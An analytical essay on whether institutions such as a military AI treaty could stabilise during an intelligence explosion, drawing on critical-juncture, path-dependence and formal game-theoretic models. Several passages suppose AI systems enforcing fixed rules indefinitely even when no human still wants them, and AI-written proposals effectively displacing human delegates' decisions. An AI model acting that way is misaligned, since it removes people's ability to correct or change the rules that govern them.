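# Whether Institutions Can Settle While Rapid Change Continues After an Intelligence Explosion

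## The question and the terms it uses

Political scientists who study how institutions develop often divide the process into a short phase, when people can choose the rules, and a later phase lasting decades, when those rules hold and limit what people can do. This division is based on cases such as the party systems of western Europe and the labour politics of Latin America, where there was time for the long phase to follow. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and their capability grows very fast, might leave no time for a long phase, or it might make the first set of rules permanent.

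Suppose that in the first year of such an explosion the leading military powers sign a treaty on military AI. It forbids AI systems to launch nuclear weapons without a human order, caps the computing power each side may use for automated weapons research, and sets up an inspectorate. States could plausibly want such a treaty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that a state could use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could lead its rivals to act pre-emptively. They want governments to consider negotiating agreements against destabilising uses of AI, and to fund research into verifying them.

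A *settled path* is the long period of stability that, according to the theory, follows a critical juncture. The treaty, for example, might last for generations. The inspectorate would hire and train staff, and armies would plan their budgets around the caps. Fifty years later, diplomats would still argue about what Article 4 means, but no one would propose scrapping the treaty.

Or the treaty might be obsolete within months. Researchers might find a way to do the capped work with a hundredth of the computing power, a weapon might appear that the treaty doesn't cover, or one signatory might get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others' restraint. The parties then sign a new treaty, and it becomes obsolete too. *Reopening* is when a settled institutional question becomes a real choice again. If it happens continually, the long phase never arrives.

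The remaining possibility is that the signatories, who do not trust one another, hand enforcement to AI systems built to uphold the treaty exactly as signed, and the systems keep upholding it even if nobody still wants it. *Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely, and *AI-enforced permanence* is lock-in that AI systems produce by upholding a fixed set of rules or values indefinitely. Whether engineers could build such systems is a separate dispute.

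### Institutions, junctures and paths

An *institution* is a set of rules, with the means of upholding them, that structures how people or organisations deal with one another. Examples include the treaty and its inspectorate, a constitution, and the rule of the road. Scholars use the term broadly. In *Critical Junctures*, a survey of the field, Capoccia counts organisations, formal rules, public policies and whole political regimes as institutions.

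An *institutional equilibrium* is a state in which no one with the power to change the rules would gain by changing them. People may still dislike the rules. For example, a small signatory may detest a treaty for decades but lack the power to change it. Two kinds of event can end an equilibrium: the power to change the rules passes to someone else, or the people who hold it come to want something different. On a settled path, neither happens for a long time. Under continual reopening, progress in AI keeps causing one or the other, so each equilibrium ends soon after it forms. AI-enforced permanence is an unusual case that also meets the definition, because the rules would hold when no human had the power to change them any more, however much people stood to gain.

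A *critical juncture* is a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. Capoccia stresses the need to specify which institution a juncture is critical for, because some institutions survive a revolution unchanged, while others become open to change when the rest of politics is stable. An intelligence explosion is therefore not a critical juncture in itself, since it could open one for arms control and leave inheritance law unchanged for years.

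*Path dependence* is the process by which an early choice makes its alternatives progressively harder to reach. Many writers use the phrase more loosely, in a way that would make the whole question trivial. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates the two uses. In the broad version, which he takes from the historian William Sewell, earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. This is true of nearly everything, and would be true even of a world that replaced its treaties every year, since each new treaty would respond to the failure of the last. Pierson grants that in the broad version a path may matter precisely because it provokes a reaction in some other direction. In the narrow version, which he adopts, each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more likely, because leaving the path becomes harder.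 He quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares the process to climbing a tree, where a climber can get from one branch to another but tends to follow the one she started on. Rapid change threatens only the narrow version, because the broad one doesn't predict a settled path.

Pierson illustrates the theory with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw shifts the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, and the early draws have the most influence on it. This is why the theory emphasises *when* a thing happens, and why the first year of an explosion looks like an important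 time to sign a treaty, if the urn is a good model.

### How a choice reinforces itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference between them. At first their choices are fairly random. But the more drivers keep to one side, the more others benefit from joining them, and if one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up driving there. Nobody could predict which side it would be, because an event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might decide it.

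His formal model shows how large a lead must be to become permanent. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B; half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer who prefers B gets a payoff of *b* + *s·n*<sub>B</sub> from B and *a* + *s·n*<sub>A</sub> from A, where *b* is larger than *a*, *n* is the number of people who have already adopted each technology, and *s* is what each earlier adopter adds. She chooses A once its lead, *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. If her preference for B is worth 20 units and each earlier adopter adds 1, a lead of 21 is enough. Until one technology's lead is that large, buyers follow their own preferences and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A passes the threshold, both kinds of buyer choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never recovers.

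With the same payoffs, B can win back that buyer only through an improvement worth more to her than *s* times A's lead, minus the 20 units by which she already preferred B. With a lead of 100 the improvement must exceed 80 units; with a lead of 1,000 it must exceed 980. So A becomes harder to displace as more people adopt it, provided that nothing else changes the payoffs. Arthur acknowledges that time itself may be a major factor in changing the returns to adoption, and that his model leaves it out. In an intelligence explosion, time would have to be included. If better alternatives to a treaty appear faster than the treaty gains adherents and habits form around it, the payoffs no longer favour whatever came first.

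Arthur also describes the island's drivers as locked in, but he means something much weaker than AI-enforced permanence. He argues that small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail and that policy would have to find other means. Governments have found ways to switch whole countries. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) reproduces a list from Chris McManus's book *Right Hand, Left Hand*. Most of Austria drove on the left until the Anschluss of 1938, and Hitler made Czechoslovakia and Hungary drive on the right. Panama changed sides in 1943, largely because of the Pan American Highway. Iceland switched in 1968, Nigeria in 1972 and Ghana in 1974. These changes required a conqueror or a government that could move everyone together, and in Panama's case a change in the surroundings prompted the switch.

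Pierson, following the economist Douglass North, thinks that the forces that hold rules of the road in place also hold institutions in place, though institutions are more complicated. Arthur lists four of these forces, and each has a counterpart in the treaty. An inspectorate costs a lot to set up but little to keep running. Its staff get better at inspecting with practice. States develop laws and military doctrines that fit the treaty, which makes the treaty more useful to them. Governments that expect the treaty to survive act in ways that help it survive.

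The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disagree with Pierson, and hold that avoidable mistakes of this kind are rare in markets. If an option is better in the long run, somebody can use patents and capital markets to make money by backing it early. Pierson doesn't try to settle the economic question, but replies that the argument hardly applies to institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution and collect the returns. He expects politics to be harder to change than markets because competition and learning do less to weed out bad arrangements, politicians look only a short way ahead, and the designers of political institutions commonly build in a bias towards the status quo. People in authority can also use their power to increase the advantage that won it for them.

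It is unclear whether an intelligence explosion would make it easier or harder for institutions to settle. An inspector's training loses its value when the thing she inspects no longer exists, and a government that expects every treaty to be obsolete within a year will not rewrite its laws to fit one. But a state whose AI systems outclass everyone else's might be better able than ever to use its authority to gain more.

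### Where the two-phase picture came from

In the early 1970s the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that species stay much the same through long stretches of the fossil record and change in comparatively short bursts, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. The political scientist Stephen Krasner borrowed the idea in 1984 to describe how states develop. Pierson cites Krasner's later work as a leading example of this borrowing, but finds economics a more useful place to start than biology. He argues that most of politics has nothing like natural selection, and that evolutionary theory has no real counterpart to norms and formal institutions.

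Capoccia traces the other, older root to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan, who argued in 1967 that the party systems of western Europe resulted from decisions taken at three "crucial junctures" much earlier in each nation's history. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier made the idea a standard tool in 1991 with a study of how Latin American countries brought mass labour into politics. The state led the process in some countries and a party led it in others, and the Colliers found that this difference had long-term consequences for the kind of regime each country had. They also tied the idea explicitly to path dependence. According to EH.net's article on *path dependence*, Paul David and Arthur had developed that concept in economics, Arthur by analogy with positive feedback in the natural sciences. Pierson's 2000 article then gave political scientists a careful account of why paths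 persist.

The pattern of a burst of change followed by calm and the mechanism used to explain it came from different sources. The pattern is found in the record. The mechanism, increasing returns, is a reason to expect the calm, and it may fail even where the pattern has been regular. Some definitions hide this possibility. *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017), which builds on the Colliers' study, defines critical junctures as major episodes of institutional innovation that generate an enduring legacy. Under that definition, a founding moment whose results vanish within a year was never a critical juncture, so it can't count as evidence against the theory. The same article does treat the framework as a set of hypotheses whose fit to any given case needs careful demonstration, and the possibility of an intelligence explosion calls for the same approach.

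### AGI, the explosion and where AI stands

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The term is often used more loosely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, uses it for automated systems that outperform humans on most tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid growth in AI capability that results when AI systems take over AI research. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those add to the workforce again. This loop could start before AGI, because AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, and AI systems may therefore automate it before most other jobs. Forecasts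 differ on how fast an explosion would be and how long it would last.

Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, show that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026 and by August completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

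Whether an intelligence explosion has begun is disputed. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger one, though gains from newer systems were probably getting close. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by exactly how much (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. Some weeks earlier, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that there was no sign of any acceleration.

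### Stable and good

Whether institutions would be stable is a separate question from whether their stability would be good. On Arthur's island, the side of the road that wins only has to get ahead; it need not be the better side for the group in the long run. This hardly matters for driving, since nearly all the benefit comes from everyone choosing the same side, but it matters for a treaty. A treaty that lasts a century might keep the peace for that long, or it might preserve the advantage of whoever led AI research when it was signed. If states renegotiate a treaty every few months, they might correct its mistakes, but they might also be left with no protection they can count on.

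Whether institutions can settle during rapid change is a question about stability. A treaty that every signatory had come to hate, but that none could change, would still be stable. Pierson warns his colleagues against concluding that an arrangement that persists must be efficient or serve some function. With AI-enforced permanence, it is just as tempting to assume that a bad arrangement cannot persist, because many people find the prospect so bad that they would like it to be impossible.

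## What critical-juncture theory assumes about time

### Two comparisons

Political scientists long used "critical juncture" for almost any upheaval. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) tried to make the term more exact in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, which is the source of the definition given earlier. Under that definition, a juncture must be short relative to the path it starts. A decade might sensibly count as the juncture behind an outcome a century later, but not behind an outcome one year later. Choices must also be much more likely to affect the outcome during the juncture than before or after it.

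The definition doesn't specify how long a juncture lasts, and the junctures scholars have studied vary widely in length. The Colliers' junctures in Latin America lasted between nine and twenty-three years. Bruce Ackerman's "constitutional moments" in American history lasted up to a decade. The historian Henry Turner wrote a book about the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and Capoccia and Kelemen treat the book as a model study of a critical juncture, although Turner never uses the term.

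Continual reopening could fail both comparisons. If states replace their treaty on military AI every year, and each round of talks takes most of a year, the juncture is about as long as the path. If the choice made in the fifth year matters as much as the choice made in the first, no year's choice is especially important. AI-enforced permanence easily passes both, since the signatories choose once and later choices make no difference.

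An intelligence explosion might also fail the second comparison in a less obvious way. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a cause builds up over a long time, crosses a threshold and produces a sudden change. The probability of that change rises steadily beforehand, so there is no short period in which a decision carries unusual weight. For example, one state's lead in AI research might grow until no treaty can restrain that state, whatever its rivals sign in the first year. The first year would then not be a critical juncture for arms control, even if the treaty's collapse made it look like one.

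Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the people involved had real options. Turner concluded from the documents that the men who mattered in January 1933, hardly more than a dozen, were free to decide as they liked. A return to full democracy was no longer possible, but they could still have had a military regime instead of a Nazi one.

The juncture could be so short partly because so few people were involved. On Arthur's island, a convention emerges from the choices of many drivers, and Capoccia and Kelemen object that political scientists who borrow this model lose sight of power. Even which side of the road to drive on has often been a political decision. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard to much of Europe. Signing an arms treaty is more like this than like Arthur's island, because a few leaders can settle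 the matter quickly.

A critical juncture may also produce no change. If the military powers narrowly reject the treaty, that period may have been just as critical as if they had signed it. Capoccia and Kelemen want scholars to study such near misses, because researchers who look only at cases where something changed will get a distorted idea of what causes change.

### A score for how critical a juncture is

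Historians sometimes disagree about which of two periods was the real turning point. To clarify such disputes, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

CJ = ((*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − ln *P*<sub>1</sub>)) × ln(*T*<sub>1</sub> / *T*<sub>0</sub>)

*P*<sub>0</sub> is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is its probability afterwards. *T*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the juncture, and *T*<sub>1</sub> is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The part before the multiplication sign measures the probability jump, which is larger when the juncture raised the probability more and when the outcome was close to certain by the end. The other part depends on *temporal leverage*, which is how long a juncture's effects last divided by how long the juncture lasted. The formula uses the logarithm of temporal leverage because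 events in the distant past would otherwise get the highest scores even if they had barely changed the probabilities.

The formula is meant to make explicit what historians already do when they argue, not to calculate real scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to historical outcomes. For example, decisions made years before an outcome that raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 could be more critical than decisions made a few hours before it that raised its probability from 0.9 to 0.95. The probability part of the score comes to about 0.33 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

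The formula makes the theory's assumptions about time easy to see. *T*<sub>1</sub> originally runs to whatever outcome the historian wants to explain, but the question here is how long rules last once people have chosen them, so here *T*<sub>1</sub> is the length of the settled path. Capoccia and Kelemen do much the same with Turner's case, where they compare a juncture of one month with a regime that lasted twelve years, giving a temporal leverage of 144.

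If a ban on AI systems launching nuclear weapons has a 0.1 chance of becoming the established rule before negotiations and a 0.6 chance after them, the probability part of the score is 0.5 divided by 1.51, or about 0.33. With those probabilities fixed, only the two lengths of time affect the score.

| Length of juncture | Length of settled path | Temporal leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000,000 years | 100,000 | 3.81 |
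| 10 years | 100 years | 10 | 0.76 |
| 10 years | 10 years | 1 | 0 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 10 | 0.76 |
| 1 month | 10 months | 10 | 0.76 |

A negative score means that the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome. (The size of a negative score means little. Once the path is shorter than the juncture, a choice that mattered more gets a *lower* score, which is the reverse of what the measure is for.)

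A ten-year juncture with a hundred-year path scores the same as a one-year juncture with a ten-year path because the ratio of path to juncture is the same. Speed alone therefore does not break the theory. If an intelligence explosion compressed a century of politics into a decade, and compressed the bargaining by the same amount, junctures would still be shorter than the paths that follow them. The pattern breaks down when paths get shorter relative to junctures.

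### Which speeds up more

An intelligence explosion might not speed up both phases equally. Governments may need a year to negotiate a treaty, because they have to consult their armies and legislatures, while progress in AI makes the treaty obsolete six months after they sign it. With the same probabilities as before, this case scores −0.23. But if AI systems do most of the drafting and checking, so that the talks take one day, a treaty that lasts the same six months scores about 1.7, more than twice the score of the ten-year juncture followed by a century of stability.

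This is a serious limitation of a purely relative measure, because people plan in months and years. An inspector can't build a career on a treaty that lasts six months, and a general can't reorganise an army around it, however quickly the diplomats negotiated it. The two-phase pattern could therefore survive an intelligence explosion while the settled phases became too short to be much use. Anyone asking whether institutions will settle probably cares about how many years the settled phases last as well as the ratio.

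The processes that make a path hard to leave also take time. AI might speed up some of them, since an AI inspector could learn faster than a human one, but a government's trust in a treaty may still grow only as fast as its experience with it. If a treaty takes five years to become hard to abandon, and treaties rarely last one year, path dependence in the narrow sense doesn't develop.

Capoccia describes something close to this when he discusses "weak institutions", a term from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo. They argue that rules reinforce themselves only if someone enforces them and they stay in place long enough. Where people have repeatedly seen rules overturned or ignored, they expect it to happen again and do not invest in skills or organisations that suit the rules. This makes the rules easy to overturn again, so one struggle over them soon follows another.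 Levitsky and Murillo have much of the developing world in mind, and Capoccia concedes that critical-juncture analysis offers little help there.

This loop requires only an expectation that rules won't last, not fast technology. An intelligence explosion could create that expectation in countries whose institutions have been strong for generations. If it did, the reopening might continue for some time after technical progress slowed, because nobody would yet have a reason to invest in the latest rules.

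Capoccia and Kelemen do think absolute length matters. The longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones appear, and the less freedom the people in it have. They doubt that a long juncture can stay as open as the theory requires. By this reasoning, the founding choices of a fast explosion should be unusually free, if anyone has time to make them. The thirty days of January 1933 were enough for a dozen politicians to bargain and change their minds, but a juncture that lasted an hour might leave people with many options and no time to consider them.

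People living through an explosion would also find it hard to know which phase they were in. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, the symposium introduction that makes an enduring legacy part of the definition, warn that legacies often emerge in a zigzag. A country's politics may move to the left under a democratic government, then to the right under an authoritarian one, and then towards the centre, and an observer might mistake any of these steps for the final result. The contributors to the same symposium disagree about whether the market reforms in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture. Kenneth Roberts argues that they were, while Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman think it too early to tell. Three treaties in three years might be the start of an endless series, or they might be the zigzag that comes before a long settlement.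 (Michael Bernhard has raised a further difficulty, which is whether chronic instability can itself be a stable legacy.)

### Paths that never end

In the table, a path of a million years, close to permanent by any human standard, scores only five times as much as a path of a hundred years. An hour-long juncture followed by an ordinary century of stability would score about 4.5, higher than the million-year case. The formula can't distinguish a regime that outlasts every civilisation so far from a quick decision with a normal aftermath. A path with no end would have no finite score.

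This is a weak objection to the formula, since nobody designed it for such cases. But permanence also conflicts with what the theory's founders expected. Collier and Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991) lists what a study of a critical juncture should cover. The last items are the legacy's duration and its eventual end, which "inevitably must occur at some point". Scholars soon began asking whether the legacies described in the book had ended. Kenneth Roberts recalls a graduate class in autumn 1994 that finished with a vigorous debate about whether populism, corporatism and state-led development were over in Latin America. He left convinced that a new era had begun, and decided to write a sequel.

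Collier and Munck report an argument of Thad Dunning's, taken from Stanley Lieberson, that helps explain why legacies end. A legacy survives by reproducing itself repeatedly. Even if each repetition is very likely to succeed, the chance that all of them succeed falls quickly as their number grows. An institution with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its annual chance of ending would have to be below one in a million.

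An institution is often tested by a new weapon or a shift in power rather than by the passing of a year. If an intelligence explosion produced ten such tests a year, and the institution had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten years. AI-enforced permanence would require an enforcement system that almost never fails a test, no matter how many come.

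The Colliers studied institutions upheld by people, who die, lose interest and change their minds. Advocates of the permanence argument believe that AI systems could remove these causes of failure. If they are right, critical-juncture theory would still describe well how the process begins, since a brief period of choice would have enormous consequences. But its prediction that every legacy ends would turn out to be a generalisation from institutions upheld by people.

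### Which institution, and which of its rules

Capoccia advises specifying which institution a juncture is critical for, and that choice also affects what counts as stability. In his and Kelemen's longest example, the European Union's legal system, an obscure clause turned out to matter more than two famous rulings.

Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which came into force in 1958, let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-ranking German customs official suggested the provision, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. It gave national judges a potential ally in domestic disputes and litigants a new way to challenge national policies. It also brought the European Court a steady flow of cases, which the Court used to build precedents for bolder judgments. By acting in its own interest, each group strengthened the others'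 positions. Capoccia and Kelemen conclude that the drafting of this article was a critical juncture in the process that gave the Union something close to a constitution.

They rank the Court's landmark rulings of 1963 and 1964 much lower. These held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national laws. The European legal system could not have developed without these doctrines, but they took until 1979 to become established throughout the Community, and sixteen years is long for a juncture. The Court also had a lasting motive to expand its powers and a regular supply of cases, so if it had not ruled this way in 1963, it could well have done so later. A choice is less critical if the same people are likely to get another chance to make it.

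By that standard, a military AI treaty's rule on who can appoint inspectors may be more important than its most publicised clause, which keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches. If every signatory fears an accidental nuclear war, they will probably agree to that clause sooner or later, but the rule on inspectors might be much harder to revisit.

Article 177 also shows how law can keep changing under a rule that stays the same. The distinction between *levels of rules*, usually credited to Larry Kiser and Elinor Ostrom, separates everyday rules, the rules for making them, and the constitutional rules above both. In the military treaty, the cap on computing power is an everyday rule, and the procedure by which a commission revises the cap is a rule for making rules. The charter's rules on which states sit on the commission and how the charter can be amended are constitutional.

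The levels can change at very different speeds. Suppose the commission revises the cap every month after a month of argument. With the same probabilities as in the table, each cap scores zero. If the charter took a year to negotiate and lasts for fifty, it scores about 1.3. Whether the treaty has settled therefore depends on the level. Keeping the charter fixed while the caps change may be the most promising way for institutions to cope with rapid change, because the signatories only have to agree on how to decide and don't have to guess which weapons will exist in ten years.

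The arrangement could still fail, because a charter holds only while the states that could wreck it prefer to follow its procedures, and changes at lower levels can alter that preference. Each monthly revision might favour one side slightly, until that side is so far ahead that it no longer needs the commission. Capoccia and Kelemen want scholars to analyse the levels separately, but they accept that events at one level can influence the others. Another problem is that if AI systems propose revisions faster than the delegates can read them, the delegates keep their formal power to decide, but whoever writes the proposals makes the real decisions. An observer who looked only at the charter's text would still call it settled.

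### Stability that depends on growth

In the charter example, the upper rules survive despite the change beneath them. Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, think that in modern societies change maintains the structure. They call this *dynamic stabilisation*, and they define a society as modern when it needs economic growth, technological improvement and a high rate of cultural innovation merely to preserve its existing structure.

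The mechanism is easiest to see in a recession. Companies that stop expanding and innovating go out of business, and their workers lose their jobs. Tax revenue falls while public spending rises, and the resulting budget crisis can undermine confidence in the political system. Rosa and colleagues give the example of Greece after the financial crisis. They compare capitalist systems to a bicycle, which tips over more easily the slower it goes. They see the same need for renewal outside the economy, in elections that must keep confirming a government's right to rule and in legislatures that constantly adapt the law. Despite all this activity, they find that the basic structures hardly change.

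If Rosa and colleagues are right, institutions could remain stable during the fast change of an intelligence explosion, and an abrupt slowdown could be more dangerous to existing institutions than a boom. Rapid growth from AI might pay for pensions and public services that governments are struggling to afford, and so strengthen the political order in place when the explosion starts.

But the theory says only that a society needs some minimum rate of change to stay stable. It gives no reason to think that a society would be steadier at ten times its present rate, and Rosa and colleagues describe growth that fails to stabilise anything. Unemployment sometimes rises while the economy grows, and poverty can increase for large groups even as national income goes up. They also argue that some parts of life can't keep pace with the rest. Forests don't regrow faster when demand for wood rises, and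 people who have to adapt ever faster burn out. They write that democracy has its own pace, which can't be sped up at will and perhaps can't be sped up at all. An intelligence explosion would make this mismatch far larger than anything they discuss, because research and production might speed up enormously while elections and public debate went on at roughly their old pace.

The minimum itself is open to doubt. Japan is a possible counterexample, because its political system has not collapsed despite decades of slow growth, but its working-age population has also been shrinking. Adjusted for this, Japanese growth since 1991 is not far behind American growth, according to Triodos Bank's *Growth dependence is an unsustainable design choice*. Rosa's theory gives good reason to expect trouble if growth stops, but it is a poor guide to the effects of explosive growth.

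### Change without junctures

Some political scientists would reject the idea that unending change means institutions are continually reopened. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen belong to a school that treats institutions as arenas of conflict, where groups are always trying to bend the rules towards their own priorities. According to Capoccia, these theorists describe two common ways institutions change from within. In *layering*, people reform an institution piece by piece. In *conversion*, they reinterpret rules that stay formally the same. Either can completely transform an institution over a long period without any moment of rupture. Streeck and Thelen accept that some institutions do change in bursts separated by calm, and they note that much usually survives even a dramatic break.

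Theorists of gradual institutional change would probably describe unending change as gradual transformation and consider it common in institutions. "Gradual" can describe the size of the steps rather than their speed, so the term can apply even during an intelligence explosion. A commission that made a thousand small amendments to a treaty in one year might leave nothing of the original, although no single amendment reopened the basic question. If the signatories instead scrapped the treaty and negotiated a new one every few months, Levitsky and Murillo's cycle of breakdown and replacement would be a better description.

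How much the first year of an explosion matters depends on which description is correct. Critical-juncture theory treats the founding choice as most important. But if groups can keep modifying and reinterpreting the rules, Capoccia sees little reason to study the politics of their creation in detail. In that case, a state that didn't get the terms it wanted when the treaty was signed could expect to gain some of them later.

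## Formal models of institutions whose conditions keep changing

Neither critical-juncture theory nor the theory of gradual change specifies how much change an institution can take before it fails. Formal models are more exact, because the modeler has to state what is changing, how people respond, and when the old rules stop working. Four such models lead to different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what changes. Three come from the social sciences and one from mathematicians who study the climate, and none was developed to study AI.

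### Institutions that change their own conditions

Game theorists study how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. They call an institution *self-enforcing* if each person does best by following it as long as everyone else does. Self-enforcement readily explains why institutions last, but it makes change from within hard to explain, because nobody has a reason to depart from a self-enforcing institution. Greif and Laitin's *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004) sets out to explain how such an institution could bring about its own end.

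An institution is self-enforcing only over a range of conditions. A treaty might hold, for example, as long as no signatory is more than twice as strong as another. Conditions can shift within that range without changing how anyone behaves. But an institution also gradually alters features of society, such as wealth and people's loyalties, as a side effect, and this can widen or narrow the range. These features are called *quasi-parameters* if they can change a little without changing anyone's behavior. An analyst can treat them as fixed in the short run but not in the long run. The institution reinforces itself if their changes widen the range and undermines itself if they narrow it.

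Medieval Genoa had an institution that undermined itself. From about 1096, the city's leading clans governed together through elected consuls. Each of the two main clans wanted to seize the city, but the other was too strong to risk attacking. The peace allowed trade to grow, which made Genoa rich. This wealth is the quasi-parameter, because the clans' cooperation produced it and for a long time it didn't stop them cooperating.

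A calculation shows why wealth was dangerous. Suppose each clan gets half the city's income in peacetime, the winner of a civil war takes all of it, and fighting costs the attacker 10 units. If the income is 50 units, attacking pays only when the attacker's chance of winning is above 70 per cent. If the income is 200, a chance above 55 per cent is enough, so a small temporary advantage could start a war.

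After 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the threat kept the clans together. In the example, if exposure to the emperor raises the losses from a civil war from 10 to 40, the rich city is as safe as the poor one was, because an attacker again needs a 70 per cent chance of winning. But in 1164 civil wars in Germany unexpectedly drew the emperor away, and Genoa sank into a long civil war of its own. The city had been peaceful without an outside enemy before 1154, but by 1164 it was richer, and the clans had spent years fortifying their quarters and recruiting followers, so the peace no longer held without one.

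In 1194 the Holy Roman Emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pushed the clans into a new arrangement. Each year the city hired an outsider, the *podestà*, who governed with his own soldiers and judges, and paid him at the end of his term. A clan that seized power would have no reason to pay him, so everyone could believe he would fight any clan that tried. This kept the peace for a while, but the clans went on arming, and eventually the system collapsed too. An inspectorate for military AI could have the same weakness if it kept the signatories in balance while each built up whatever the treaty didn't cap.

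Venice had similar clans and trade, but its institution reinforced itself. From 1032 the Venetians limited the power of their elected ruler, the doge. They eventually chose him through a long series of lotteries and nominations that no clan could control, and they shared the profits of government among all the important clans. Every clan therefore had a reason to join the others against any that tried to take over. Because a private army brought little benefit, the clans weakened as the city grew richer, which made the arrangement safer.

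If Greif and Laitin are right, an intelligence explosion would speed up reinforcement in some institutions and undermining in others, so fast growth alone would not make institutions more or less stable. A treaty that shared the gains from AI research might become secure within a few years. One that relied on a balance of forces might lose its margin of stability in two years, while a similar margin lasted Genoa's consuls nearly seventy.

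Repeatedly revising arrangements at one level can strengthen an institution at another. At independence in 1960, Nigeria had three regions, each with a party that served its largest ethnic group. Governments later divided the country into twelve states, and by 1996 there were thirty-six. The federal government shared out oil money by state, so a group that could show it was distinct from its neighbours could claim a state and a budget of its own. Greif and Laitin argue that redrawing the map in this way helped to entrench the ethnic divisions on which Nigerian politics rested.

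An institution can also become harder to remove while it works less well. State pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. Both effects raise the number of pensioners per worker, which makes the pension worse value. But a growing share of voters depends on it, so political support for it rises. Greif and Laitin use this case against Pierson's account, which they think focuses too much on whether an institution's benefits are growing.

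Some formal models include several reasons why people keep following old rules when conditions shift. People can't observe everything that matters, so they rely on established rules to predict what others will do. They also have limited attention, and even when they see that change would help, they may not be able to agree on an alternative. An institution may therefore erode for years before people discover in a crisis that it no longer works. AI advisers could shorten the delay by monitoring the balance of power continuously and proposing alternatives. States could use the warning to repair a treaty in time, or one state could use it to break the treaty as soon as doing so became advantageous.

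The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Greif and Laitin accept that the line between a fixed condition and a quasi-parameter depends on what one observes. A Genoese in 1150 would have found it hard to know that wealth was the condition to watch. Greif and Laitin also leave open why two such similar cities developed such different institutions.

### Conventions that tip by accident

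*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) describes a model in which behaviour changes because people make mistakes, even though conditions stay the same. In Genoa, by contrast, conditions changed for decades before behaviour did. Many different players repeatedly play a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others do, as on Arthur's island. Each player knows only part of what others did in the past and chooses the best reply to that, but occasionally someone makes a mistake. A single mistake usually has no lasting effect. If enough people make the same mistake at about the same time, though, copying them becomes the best reply, and the whole group moves to a new convention. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a closely related model in the same year.

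How long a convention lasts depends on how often people err and how many errors it takes to tip it. Suppose each player errs with probability ε in any round, and the convention tips when *k* particular players err in the same round. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability ε<sup>*k*</sup> per round, so the average wait is ε<sup>−*k*</sup> rounds.

For example, four military powers might by convention warn one another before they test a new weapon. Suppose the convention breaks down only if all four forget in the same round of tests, and each independently forgets 5 per cent of the time. The average wait for a breakdown is then 160,000 rounds, or 160,000 years at one round a year. If AI-run weapons programmes hold a thousand rounds a year, the wait falls to 160 years. But if AI also cuts each power's chance of forgetting to 0.5 per cent, the wait rises to 1.6 million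 years.

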